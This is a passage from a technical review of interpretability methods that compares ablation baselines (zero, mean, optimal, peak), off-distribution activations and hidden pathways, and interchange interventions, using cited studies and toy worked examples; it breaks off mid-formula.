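Li and Subramani conclude that their findings about specificity hold under mean ablation, and they are right about the direction of the gaps. But the correlations they report cannot show that the gaps stay the same size. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, regardless of the line's slope and intercept, both of which affect the specificity gap.

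In an invented example with three tasks, ablating a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by the same amount under zero and mean ablation, but ablating either of the other two circuits lowers it by 10 points less under mean ablation.

| Tested task | Drop, own circuit, both baselines | Drop, each other circuit, zero | Drop, each other circuit, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 30 |
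| C | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The gap rises from 20 to 30 points for every task, but the drops under zero and mean ablation still have a correlation of 0.99 across the nine combinations of circuit and task. Most of the variation in the drops comes from task A being more fragile than task C, which is true under both baselines. The gap removes this difference because it compares drops on the same task.

For neuron circuits, the gaps under the two baselines correlate at 0.93 for EAP-IG and 0.85 for RelP. These correlations do not show whether the gaps grew or shrank overall, because adding the same number to every gap would not change the correlation. For EAP-IG component circuits, the gaps are so close to zero that Li and Subramani call their correlations uninformative at low thresholds. A better check would be to compare the average change between baselines in drops from a task's own circuit with the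 average change in drops from the other circuits. If these averages differ, the modularity score has shifted, even if the drops correlate strongly.

### Agreement units and a single pooled mean

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) also compared zero and mean ablation in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, and found even higher correlations, but for a different reason. They studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, treating each individual number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activation sizes differed most reliably between grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical partners.

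They found that different kinds of agreement share units. Subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("these hats"), and agreement between a pronoun and the word it refers back to ("the girls saw themselves") shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with phenomena unrelated to agreement. These figures come from activations, so the ablation baseline cannot affect them.

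Kryvosheieva and colleagues used ablation only to check that the units selected for a phenomenon matter for that same phenomenon. They did not ablate the units for one kind of agreement and test another, so the study has no cross drop and does not show whether the models use the shared units for both kinds. The next table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from ablating the selected units and from ablating random ones.

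| Share of units | Baseline | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

The correlation between the drops under zero and mean ablation was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma 3 4B, and 0.541 in GPT2-XL. But the table shows that mean ablation cut the advantage of selected over random units by about two thirds. Ablating the selected units did almost the same damage as under zero ablation, while the damage from ablating random units more than tripled.

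Their choice of mean explains much of this. Kryvosheieva and colleagues averaged the activations of all units in all layers at the last word of the grammatical sentences, and set every ablated unit to that average. Their stated aim was to give each unit the value it typically takes on grammatical sentences. A pooled mean does not do that, because different units have different typical values. If four units average 8, −8, 1 and −1, the pooled mean is 0, far from the typical value of the first two.

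In terms of the mean-plus-deviation decomposition, let unit i have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Setting it to a constant m changes it by an average squared amount of

(μᵢ − m)² + σᵢ²

When the pooled mean is close to zero, this is almost the same as the change under zero ablation, μᵢ² + σᵢ². In the five models with the highest correlations, the pooled means had magnitudes of about 0.0001 or less. Mean ablation in these models was therefore practically the same as zero ablation, and near-perfect agreement was almost guaranteed. This doesn't imply that the individual units had averages near zero, or that the results would hold if each unit were set to its own mean.

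Only the other two models provide a real test. In GPT2-XL, the pooled mean often differed significantly from zero. Kryvosheieva and colleagues do not explain the lower correlation in Gemma.

The published averages suggest that, in Gemma and GPT2-XL combined, mean-ablating random units lowered accuracy at least as much as mean-ablating selected ones. The average drop from ablating random units rose from 1.68 points under zero ablation to 5.82 under mean ablation, a total increase of 29 points across the seven models. If results for the five near-zero models did not change, Gemma and GPT2-XL account for all of that increase. By the same reasoning, mean-ablating their selected units lowered accuracy by about 27 points in total. The comparison also assumes that ablating random units did not improve accuracy in these two models under zero ablation, but it casts doubt on the mean-ablation result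 as confirmation for them.

Ablating random units may do more damage here because the pooled mean is an unusual value for most of them, especially if a few units with very large activations determine it. The increase therefore does not show that random units are important for grammar. Setting each unit to its own mean would remove that source of damage and make the comparison with random units more informative.

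### What a mean is taken over

"Mean ablation" is thus a name for several baselines, some close to the original activation and others close to zero. Suppose that a neuron averages 9 at the equals sign of an addition prompt and 1 at each of the four earlier positions, and that the average over all the model's neurons is 0.01. At the equals sign, the possible replacements are:

| Replacement | Value |
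|---|---|
| Mean of this neuron at this position | 9 |
| Mean of this neuron over all five positions | 2.6 |
| Mean over all neurons | 0.01 |
| Zero | 0 |

If a later layer depends on this neuron staying above 6 at the equals sign, only the first of the four replacements is harmless. Li and Subramani use the first kind of mean, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues use the third. The choice of inputs also adds variation.

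The ambiguity is greater when researchers replace weights instead of activations. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set some or all of the weights in individual matrices to zero in five models with about one billion parameters, then scored the models' writing for symptoms of aphasia. Lesions to attention matrices and MLP matrices produced different mixtures of symptoms.

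To check the choice of zero as the replacement value, they replaced the weights with means in one model, Gemma 3 1B. They tried the mean of the whole matrix, of each row and of each column, and measured simple features of the generated text, such as length and repetition, rather than symptoms. The next table compares the results with those of zero replacement. The cosine is 1 if a mean replacement gives the same pattern of differences between attention and MLP lesions as zero does, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

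| Replacement | Size of inserted weights relative to those removed | Cosine with the zero pattern | Distance of the text from the zero version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the matrix | 0.002 | 0.81 | 1.37 |
| Mean of each row | 0.025 | 0.38 | 2.46 |
| Mean of each column | 0.049 | 0.40 | 2.70 |

The distance between attention and MLP lesions was 1.16, in the same units as the last column. Every change of replacement therefore altered the text more than switching between attention and MLP lesions did, even though the matrix mean was almost zero. Small changes in a model's predictions can make its generated text diverge, which probably accounts for some of these distances.

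The choice of baseline affected the amount of damage less than its pattern. Roll and colleagues also measured how far each lesion shifted the model's next-word predictions, and using the column mean changed the size of this shift by a factor of about 1.5 in the median case. In the main text, they describe the check as giving "highly similar findings", which fits the matrix mean better than the row and column means. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they call the row and column means less clean as controls for behaviour.

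A mean weight also does something different from a mean activation. If row i of a matrix W holds the weights into output i, and x is the input, then the output is normally Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. Replacing the whole row by its mean w̄ᵢ gives

w̄ᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ

which still varies with the input. Mean ablation of an activation would fix the output at one value, whereas this replacement makes it follow the sum of the inputs. Even a small w̄ᵢ can have a noticeable effect when that sum is large. The row-mean result is thus weak evidence about what ordinary mean ablation would have shown.

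### Five heads for mathematics

Zero and mean ablation agree closely in a test of attention heads that Bair, Xu and colleagues report in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). They zeroed random subsets of heads, recorded accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. In Llama 3.1 8B, they ablated the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows average losses in percentage points with their standard deviations, and the last column averages four general benchmarks.

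| Baseline | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 60.2 ± 4.3 | 1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | 36.3 ± 5.9 | 55.4 ± 9.4 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |

The mathematics losses are slightly smaller under mean ablation, but the differences are well within the spread between runs. Under both baselines, some heads matter a great deal for mathematics and very little for the general benchmarks.

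The roles of these heads help explain the agreement. Two of them account for most of the damage, and Bair and colleagues cite earlier work that found that one attends to the first number in an arithmetic expression and the other to the second. The numbers change from problem to problem, so a mean over many problems would remove the information the task needs, just as zero does. Bair and colleagues do not state in the appendix what they averaged over, but this may matter less for these two heads than for a part that supplies a constant.

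Bair and colleagues' method of selecting heads also favours agreement between zero and mean ablation. Some heads in the first two layers damaged many tasks when zeroed, and Bair and colleagues removed these "universal heads" from the task-specific sets. Zeroing one of them, L1H29, lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points, code by 63.4 and the general benchmarks by 37.9. The remaining heads did little damage outside their own task under zero ablation, so the main open question was whether mean ablation would show more.

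Bair and colleagues report mean ablation only for the mathematics heads, but the universal heads would be a harder test of the baseline. One of them, L0H31, directs most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so its output may vary little between prompts. If replacing a universal head's output with its mean at each position restored performance on every task, the tasks would all depend on a constant rather than on information that the head computes from the prompt. If the damage remained, the case that the tasks share a computation would be stronger.

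## Activations the network never produces

Mean-ablating a universal head is informative only if the later layers can handle the mean. In training, they received only the outputs that the head produces on real text, and the average of those outputs may not be one of them. A fall in accuracy or a cross drop could therefore come from the unfamiliar value.

### Unfamiliar values and unfamiliar combinations

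An activation can be off-distribution because its value never occurs. The unit in Example 1 takes only the values 3 and 5, but zero ablation sets it to 0 and mean ablation sets it to 4.

An activation can also be off-distribution when each of its values is ordinary but the combination never occurs. Suppose units U and V take the values (3, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 5) but never (5, 3). Replacing U's value on a (3, 3) input with its value from a (5, 5) input produces (5, 3). Resample and counterfactual ablation can create such combinations, although they never give a single unit an unfamiliar value. Zero and mean ablation can create both unfamiliar values and unfamiliar combinations. For example, a unit may often be silent but always active when certain other units are, so zeroing it while they are active creates a combination the network never produces.

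Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates between activations almost always risks creating one the network never produces. In their simplest case, the ordinary activations of two units fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one activation lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the first activation and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from the centre.

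Swaps all stay within the set of ordinary activations only if that set contains every combination of the values its units take. A convex set meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Units that vary together do not fill a box, so at least one swap produces a combination outside the set. The proof does not establish how many swaps do so or how much the network's behaviour changes.

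Resampling a whole group of neurons from one input preserves the combinations of values inside the group, but the group may no longer match the rest of the network. Drawing each neuron's value from a different input also breaks up the combinations inside the group. Replacing an entire layer at every word position with its values from another input would avoid both problems, but the later layers would then process that other input, and the experiment would not show what any part of the layer does.

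Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention inside a network creates a combination of activations that the network would not normally produce. They consider it too strict to require that interventions avoid this, because a new combination does no harm if the later layers treat it like the original. The requirement is also too lenient, because a combination that the network does normally produce can still make it treat one input as another.

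### Measuring how unusual an activation is

One common detector is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations, μ is their mean over ordinary inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit varies and which units vary together. For a single unit, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. It can detect some unusual combinations of activations, because a deviation that goes against the usual correlations gives a larger distance.

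However, it measures distance from the mean, so the mean itself always counts as typical, even if the network never produces it. The unit that takes only the values 3 and 5, equally often, has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Its two natural values are at a distance of 1, while 4, which never occurs, is at a distance of 0. The next table shows the same fault in the network with U and V, where U has a mean of 3.67.

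| State (U, V) | How it arises | Occurs without intervention | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), (3, 5) or (5, 5) | Ordinary run | Yes | 1.41 |
| (5, 3) | Swapping U from a (5, 5) input into a (3, 3) input | No | 2.83 |
| (3.67, 5) | Mean-ablating U when V is 5 | No | 0.82 |
| (0, 5) | Zeroing U when V is 5 | No | 4.95 |

The detector flags the swapped and zero-ablated states as atypical, but it scores the mean-ablated state as more typical than any state the network produces. Measuring the distance to the nearest ordinary activation would avoid this error.

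Grant and colleagues mainly use the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set of activations must move to match another set. They apply it to three intervention methods: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS is an interchange intervention on learned directions rather than on neurons. It trains a change of coordinates so that swapping some of the new coordinates between two inputs gives the output that a hypothesis predicts.

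For all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this difference does not invalidate the methods. They tested none of the four ablation baselines, although their proof covers swaps of individual neurons.

### Harmless states and hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless when later computation ignores it. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, a change v has no effect when Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh. They extend this idea to everything that follows a layer. If ψ stands for all the later computation and X for a set of activations, the behavioural null-space is

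N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

For example, if later layers use only the sign of an activation, any change that keeps the sign is harmless. In Task B of Example 1, any value between 2 and 6 is harmless, including the unfamiliar value 4. Whether a change is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that doesn't affect the output may still alter intermediate steps, and so mislead a researcher studying them.

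A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit or circuit that stays inactive on ordinary inputs but influences the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how this can happen. Its layer h has four activations, which feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

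The network answers A if the sum of the three units is positive and B otherwise. The intervention adds the difference between the average A activation and the average B activation, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to turn a B input into an A. The last row of the table follows from the same weights but is not in the paper.

| Activation h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
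| Second A input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Average of the A inputs: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

The intervention succeeds on both B inputs, but on the first it succeeds only because it activates u₃, which no ordinary input activates. A researcher who looked only at the network's answers would think they had found how it recognizes an A.

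Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. The answer then returns to B, which they take to confirm that the divergence caused the original flip. But for both B inputs, that nearest point is the average in the last row. The check therefore also rejects the second flip, even though it went through u₁, a unit the network normally uses.

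The last row also shows how mean ablation can create a false dependence. Both A inputs get the answer A, but their average gets the answer B. If a task used only A inputs and a researcher mean-ablated h over them, the network would get every answer wrong, even though replacing h with either of its natural values would leave every answer right.

Hidden pathways can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a context signal. The network would normally produce C only when the signal exceeds 1, but after the intervention a signal above 0.75 is enough. With a weaker signal, the intervention appears to work as intended. They call this a dormant behavioural change and advise researchers to test interventions in several contexts. In a modularity study, a cross drop of zero on one set of prompts may not hold for other prompts from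 the same task.

### Two opposite errors in a cross drop

When unfamiliar activations disrupt the network generally, cross drops rise and separate parts look shared. But if a hidden pathway restores the right answer after an ablation, the cross drop is too small, and a part that the task uses looks independent of that task.

A single swap can produce both errors in the network with U and V. Suppose a later unit computes r = max(0, U − V), which is 0 in all three ordinary states and 2 at (5, 3). Let L be the network's margin in favor of the right answer, so that it answers correctly when L is positive. L = 4 − U + r for task B and L = 1 − r for task C. Without intervention, the network gets task B right when U is 3 and wrong when U is 5, and it always gets task C right, so only task B depends on U.

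A researcher tests both tasks on inputs in state (3, 3), taking U's replacement from a (5, 5) input.

| Task | L before the swap | L after the swap | L after the swap if r stayed at 0 | Measured drop (points) | Drop if r stayed at 0 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, which uses U | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 100 |
| C, which does not | 1 | −1 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The experiment gives the wrong result on both tasks, although 5 is an ordinary value for U and 3 for V. The average cross drop is 50 points in both of the last two columns, so the two errors cancel when the score is averaged over tasks. Such errors may not always cancel, and an average can't show which one is larger.

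*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes an automatic check for such problems. It flags swapped activations with a large Mahalanobis distance, then labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. The check would wrongly label the activations harmless on task B, where the effect is small because a hidden pathway cancels it. The pernicious label could also be wrong, since a large effect is expected when a part really matters. Nadaf calls the check only a partial remedy.

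### Training swaps to stay close to ordinary activations

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence with the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which Grant had introduced in earlier work. For each swap, they find natural inputs on which the relevant variables already have the values that the swap should produce. They average the activations on these inputs to get a target, h_CL, and penalize the altered activation ĥ for differing from it:

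L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The total loss is ε L_CL + L_DAS, where ε weights the penalty L_CL, and L_DAS is lower when swaps give the predicted output. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing accuracy.

In a synthetic task with ten classes, a modified CL loss was applied only to the directions that carry the variables, without L_DAS. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy on the predicted outputs stayed above 99% with either loss. Directions trained with the CL loss also worked better when transferred to classes with a different spacing. Across 30 such tests, the distance in training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy after transfer.

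This is useful for methods that learn which directions to swap. Ablating a fixed set of neurons involves no learned directions, so the loss can't repair it. The target is also an average, and the small network above outputs B for the average of the A activations. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces all divergence, not just the pernicious kind, and that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways.

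### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell harmless divergence from pernicious divergence in a real model, where nobody knows which pathways an intervention has activated. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoid this problem by adding hidden pathways to four trained language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks are subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

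Each added unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the highest value that u·x reaches on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u activates the unit, which then favours one of the answers.

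An intervention counts as successful if the model gives the other prompt's answer. Repeating it with the planted pathways switched off shows whether it succeeded for the wrong reason. If the answer changes back, the success depended on a planted pathway. This test determined whether that was the case for each of about 1.4 million interventions.

Liu and Chen used four kinds of pathway. The first consists of new units, the second adds extra input to one existing neuron, and the third spreads that input over 64 neurons. All three leave at least one neuron outside its usual range. The fourth spreads the input over 128 neurons and caps each one to keep it within its usual range, so only the combination of their values is unusual.

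Three of the tested detectors measure the altered activation itself, using its distance to the nearest natural activation, its distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations (local PCA), or its Mahalanobis distance. A fourth, proposed by Grant and colleagues, tests whether adding the altered activation's unusual component to ordinary runs changes their outputs.

The paper's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), repeats the intervention while clamping each neuron in later layers to the range it has on natural runs with the same answer. LD is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other, and LD_clamped is the same difference with the clamp applied.

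HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / (median |LD| on natural runs)

If LD is 4 after the intervention and 1 under clamping, it has dropped by 3. With a median of 3, HPC is 1, which means unusual activity contributed as much to LD as a typical preference. In the network with U and V, clamping r to 0 would reveal both errors. A variant first moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones, which may also correct unusual combinations.

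The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Chance is 0.5. Each range covers the averages for different models, tasks and kinds of pathway.

| Detector | Some neuron leaves its usual range | All neurons stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
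| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC, each neuron clamped to its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, activations first moved towards natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first two detectors often do worse than chance, which means that interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. As a detector, the Mahalanobis distance ranges from fairly good to worse than chance, so a small distance does not guarantee that an intervention is safe. In a separate test on a synthetic network, a Mahalanobis threshold that caught 90% of pernicious cases also flagged 99.6% of harmless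 ones.

HPC does much better when a neuron leaves its usual range, but this is partly by design, because clamping a new unit to its usual value of 0 is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. In the last column, which is the more demanding test, the second version of HPC scored 0.73 to 0.85 on five of the six pairings of a larger model with a task, but was no better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen consider detecting unusual combinations an open problem.

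In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps and shifts had an HPC above 1, the threshold for unusual activity. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when it was barred from using the main directions of variation. About 30% of its successes on agreement exceeded the threshold, but without planted pathways this does not confirm that the mechanism was wrong. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when all neurons stayed in range. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence only against pathways that push neurons out of range.

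These interventions try to change an answer, whereas a modularity study often tests whether an answer stays the same. No one has measured how often hidden pathways preserve accuracy on one task after zero or mean ablation of another task's neurons. If ablating the neurons used for addition leaves verb agreement intact, a researcher could repeat the ablation while clamping later neurons to their ordinary ranges. A drop in verb-agreement accuracy would suggest that unusual activity had preserved it. But later layers may also compensate for the clamping, and the test probably wouldn't detect hidden pathways whose neurons stay within their ordinary ranges.

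### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson define the constant used in optimal ablation as

a* = argmin over a of E_{x∼D} [ℒ(M(x; a), M(x))]

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the part set to a, and ℒ measures the difference between them. In practice, gradient descent adjusts the constant a, starting from the mean.

Optimal ablation changes the apparent location of an ability as well as the amount of damage. Li and Janson looked for the attention layers in GPT-2-XL that retrieve facts about a named subject. They corrupted the subject's name, then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer returned. When they corrupted the name with random noise, the best group restored 20.2%, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored 7.0% on average. When they replaced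 the name with an optimal constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. The best group therefore restored about 25 times as much as the middle groups, compared with about 3 times as much under random noise.

If a cross drop measured as loss is still large under the optimal constant for the tested task, no constant can replace the part, which is strong evidence that the task uses information that varies in the part. A cross drop of zero is less informative. In Example 2, of the values that the switch unit c takes, task B needs 1 and task C needs 0. But any constant between 0 and 1/3, such as 0.2, gives the right answer on both tasks. Optimal ablation would therefore find that neither task depends on the switch, because it can use a value the switch never takes.

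The search for an optimal constant may also bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for a task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. If such mechanisms do exist, a search can find them. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that push neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task went through those pathways. DAS has more freedom than a search for one constant, but both use gradient descent to find whatever gives the desired output.

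### Using the most common value

Peak activation centering, or peak ablation, sets each neuron to its most common value. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama find this value by dividing a neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and taking the centre of the fullest one. They expect a neuron to stay at a default value unless the input contains something relevant to it. Most of the neurons they examined had symmetric activations centred near zero, but some had two peaks, neither at zero. The mean activation of such a neuron can fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron rarely takes.

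One study ablated random sets of attention neurons in four models and measured how often each model predicted the right word or image label. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, with half of its attention neurons ablated.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
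| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, but its advantage over mean ablation was only 1.5 to 2.1 points and was clearly larger than the spread between runs only in Mistral. With 90% of neurons ablated, peak ablation did worse than both zero and mean ablation in RoBERTa. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels, so the poor results for resampling are weak evidence of how it would perform with a suitable reference distribution.

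Pochinkov and colleagues did not compare tasks, so they report no cross drops. Peak ablation should barely change a neuron on tasks that leave it at its default value, which would keep cross drops low. Peak ablation is therefore reasonable if a module means a set of neurons that become active for one task, but it misses tasks that depend on the default value. It can also create unfamiliar combinations of activations. If two neurons always have matching values, setting one to its most common value breaks the match whenever the other has a different value.

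The toy networks show how these choices affect cross drops, in percentage points.

| Baseline | Example 1, task B | Example 2, task B | Example 2, task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peak, if the switch is usually on | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Peak, if the switch is usually off | 0 | 50 | 0 |

In Example 2, the result of peak ablation depends on whether the switch is on for more than half of the inputs in D. Adding a few inputs could therefore reverse the result for both tasks.

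### When a fixed value is the right choice

Off-distribution activations are a problem for learning how the intact network works, but not necessarily for finding out whether a part can be deleted. Li and Janson justify ablation by asking how well the model could perform a task without the part. On this view, a constant is a suitable replacement because it carries no information about the input, unlike a value from a paired input.

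A pruned network runs permanently in the states that the ablation creates. If zeroing a part disrupts the later layers, that disruption and the resulting drop in accuracy will remain after pruning. If a hidden pathway restores the right answer, the pruned network will keep that benefit too. When the replacement is a mean or an optimal constant, the engineer can usually add its effect to the next layer's biases and then remove the part. Choosing the least harmful constant is therefore reasonable when the goal is pruning.

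A network that can work without a part may still use that part when nothing is ablated. Training the network with dropout could make zero ablation a fairer test of what a part contributes, because later layers would learn to treat a zero as missing information. But Li and Janson note that retraining produces a different network from the one under study, and that dropout favors spreading the same computation over many parts, which tends to make the network less modular.

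## Swapping activations between inputs to test independence

Replacing part of a network with a constant can show whether the network performs a task without that part, but not what information the part passes on. Interchange interventions test this directly. The researcher hypothesizes what the part represents, copies its activation from one input into a run on another, and checks whether the network's answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.

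### From a hypothesis to a score

The method comes from work on causal abstraction, which treats a network as carrying out an algorithm if changes to the network and changes to the algorithm have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Causal Abstraction* with a task on two pairs of shapes. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The hypothesis is that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

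| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesised variable | Whether the second pair matches |
| Claimed location | Four of the eight neurons in the first hidden layer |
| Base input | Pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square (answer: False) |
| Source input | Square, pentagon, triangle, triangle (answer: False) |
| Swap | Run the network on the base input, with the four neurons set to their values on the source input |
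| Predicted output | True, because the first pair matches in the base input and the second pair matches in the source input |

The right answer to both inputs is False, so the network cannot produce the predicted True by repeating either answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the predicted output) / (swaps tested)

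If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) equals ordinary accuracy. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm. Each input contains four shapes, and each shape can be one of three kinds, so there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable. They report that every swap matched the algorithm's prediction.

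### Four swaps and one failure

Independence requires two predictions to hold. If part P carries only variable A, swapping P's activations between inputs should change the answer to task A exactly as changing A would, and it should not change the answer to task B.

This example uses the inputs and tasks of Example 1, where the network must output a for task A and b for task B. Unit p has activation 3a + b and unit q has activation 3b. The network outputs sign(p) for task A and sign(p + q) for task B. Without intervention, it gets both tasks right on all four inputs. A researcher claims that p carries only a and tests this on the base input a = −1, b = +1, where p is −2 and q is 3.

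| Source (a, b) | p after the swap | Predicted answers (A, B) | p + q | Actual answers (A, B) | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 4 | +1, +1 | 7 | +1, +1 | Yes |
| (+1, −1) | 2 | +1, +1 | 5 | +1, +1 | Yes |
| (−1, +1) | −2 | −1, +1 | 1 | −1, +1 | Yes |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | −1, +1 | −1 | −1, −1 | No, task B changed |

IIA is 100% on task A and 75% on task B. In the last row, the base and source have the same a, so the swap should have changed nothing. The answer to task B changes because p also depends slightly on b. Each of the other three base inputs also has one failure, so the scores are the same over all 16 pairs.

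Zero and mean ablation do not detect this. The average of p is 0, so both methods set p to 0. This makes task A a tie and leaves task B with sign(3b), the right answer. Accuracy drops by 50 points on task A and 0 points on task B, exactly as expected if the unit served only task A.

### What the prediction adds

Resample ablation also detects the leak, because it performs the same 16 runs and differs only in scoring each answer against the right answer for the original input. On task B, accuracy falls to 75%, the same as IIA. On task A, accuracy falls to 50% while IIA is 100%. The drop in accuracy shows that task A depends on something in p. The IIA shows that the answer follows the source's a every time, so p controls the answer as hypothesized.

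Many kinds of damage can cause a 50-point drop. Zeroing the switch c in Example 2 lowered the score on task B by 50 points, but c carries no information about b, and copying c from another test input never transfers that input's b. Geiger and colleagues draw the same distinction. They write an ablation as a hypothesis with a single on-off variable for whether the concept has been removed, and testing it can show that a network uses the concept but not how. Their framework also assigns meaning only to activations that some input produces. Since p is never 0 on an ordinary run, the hypothesis that p carries a makes no prediction about zero ablation.

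Like counterfactual ablation, the swap cannot reveal dependence on anything the two inputs share. If every source had had the same b as the base, p would have looked independent of b. A prediction of no change is also easy to satisfy, since a unit connected to nothing would score 100% on task B and 50% on task A in the table above. The researcher should therefore report the two scores separately and draw sources that vary in both a and b. Even then, a swap can give the predicted answer through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, as Liu and Chen showed with planted pathways.

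### When every swap flips a decision and no deletion does

Swaps and ablations can also disagree about whether a part matters at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for networks that meet three conditions. Each part adds its contribution to a running total, the decision depends on whether a weighted sum of that total is positive or negative, and deleting one part leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. The theorem compares two inputs on opposite sides of the decision. If α(x) is how active a part is on input x, and β is its weight in the decision, then

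change in the score from a swap = β × (α(source) − α(base))

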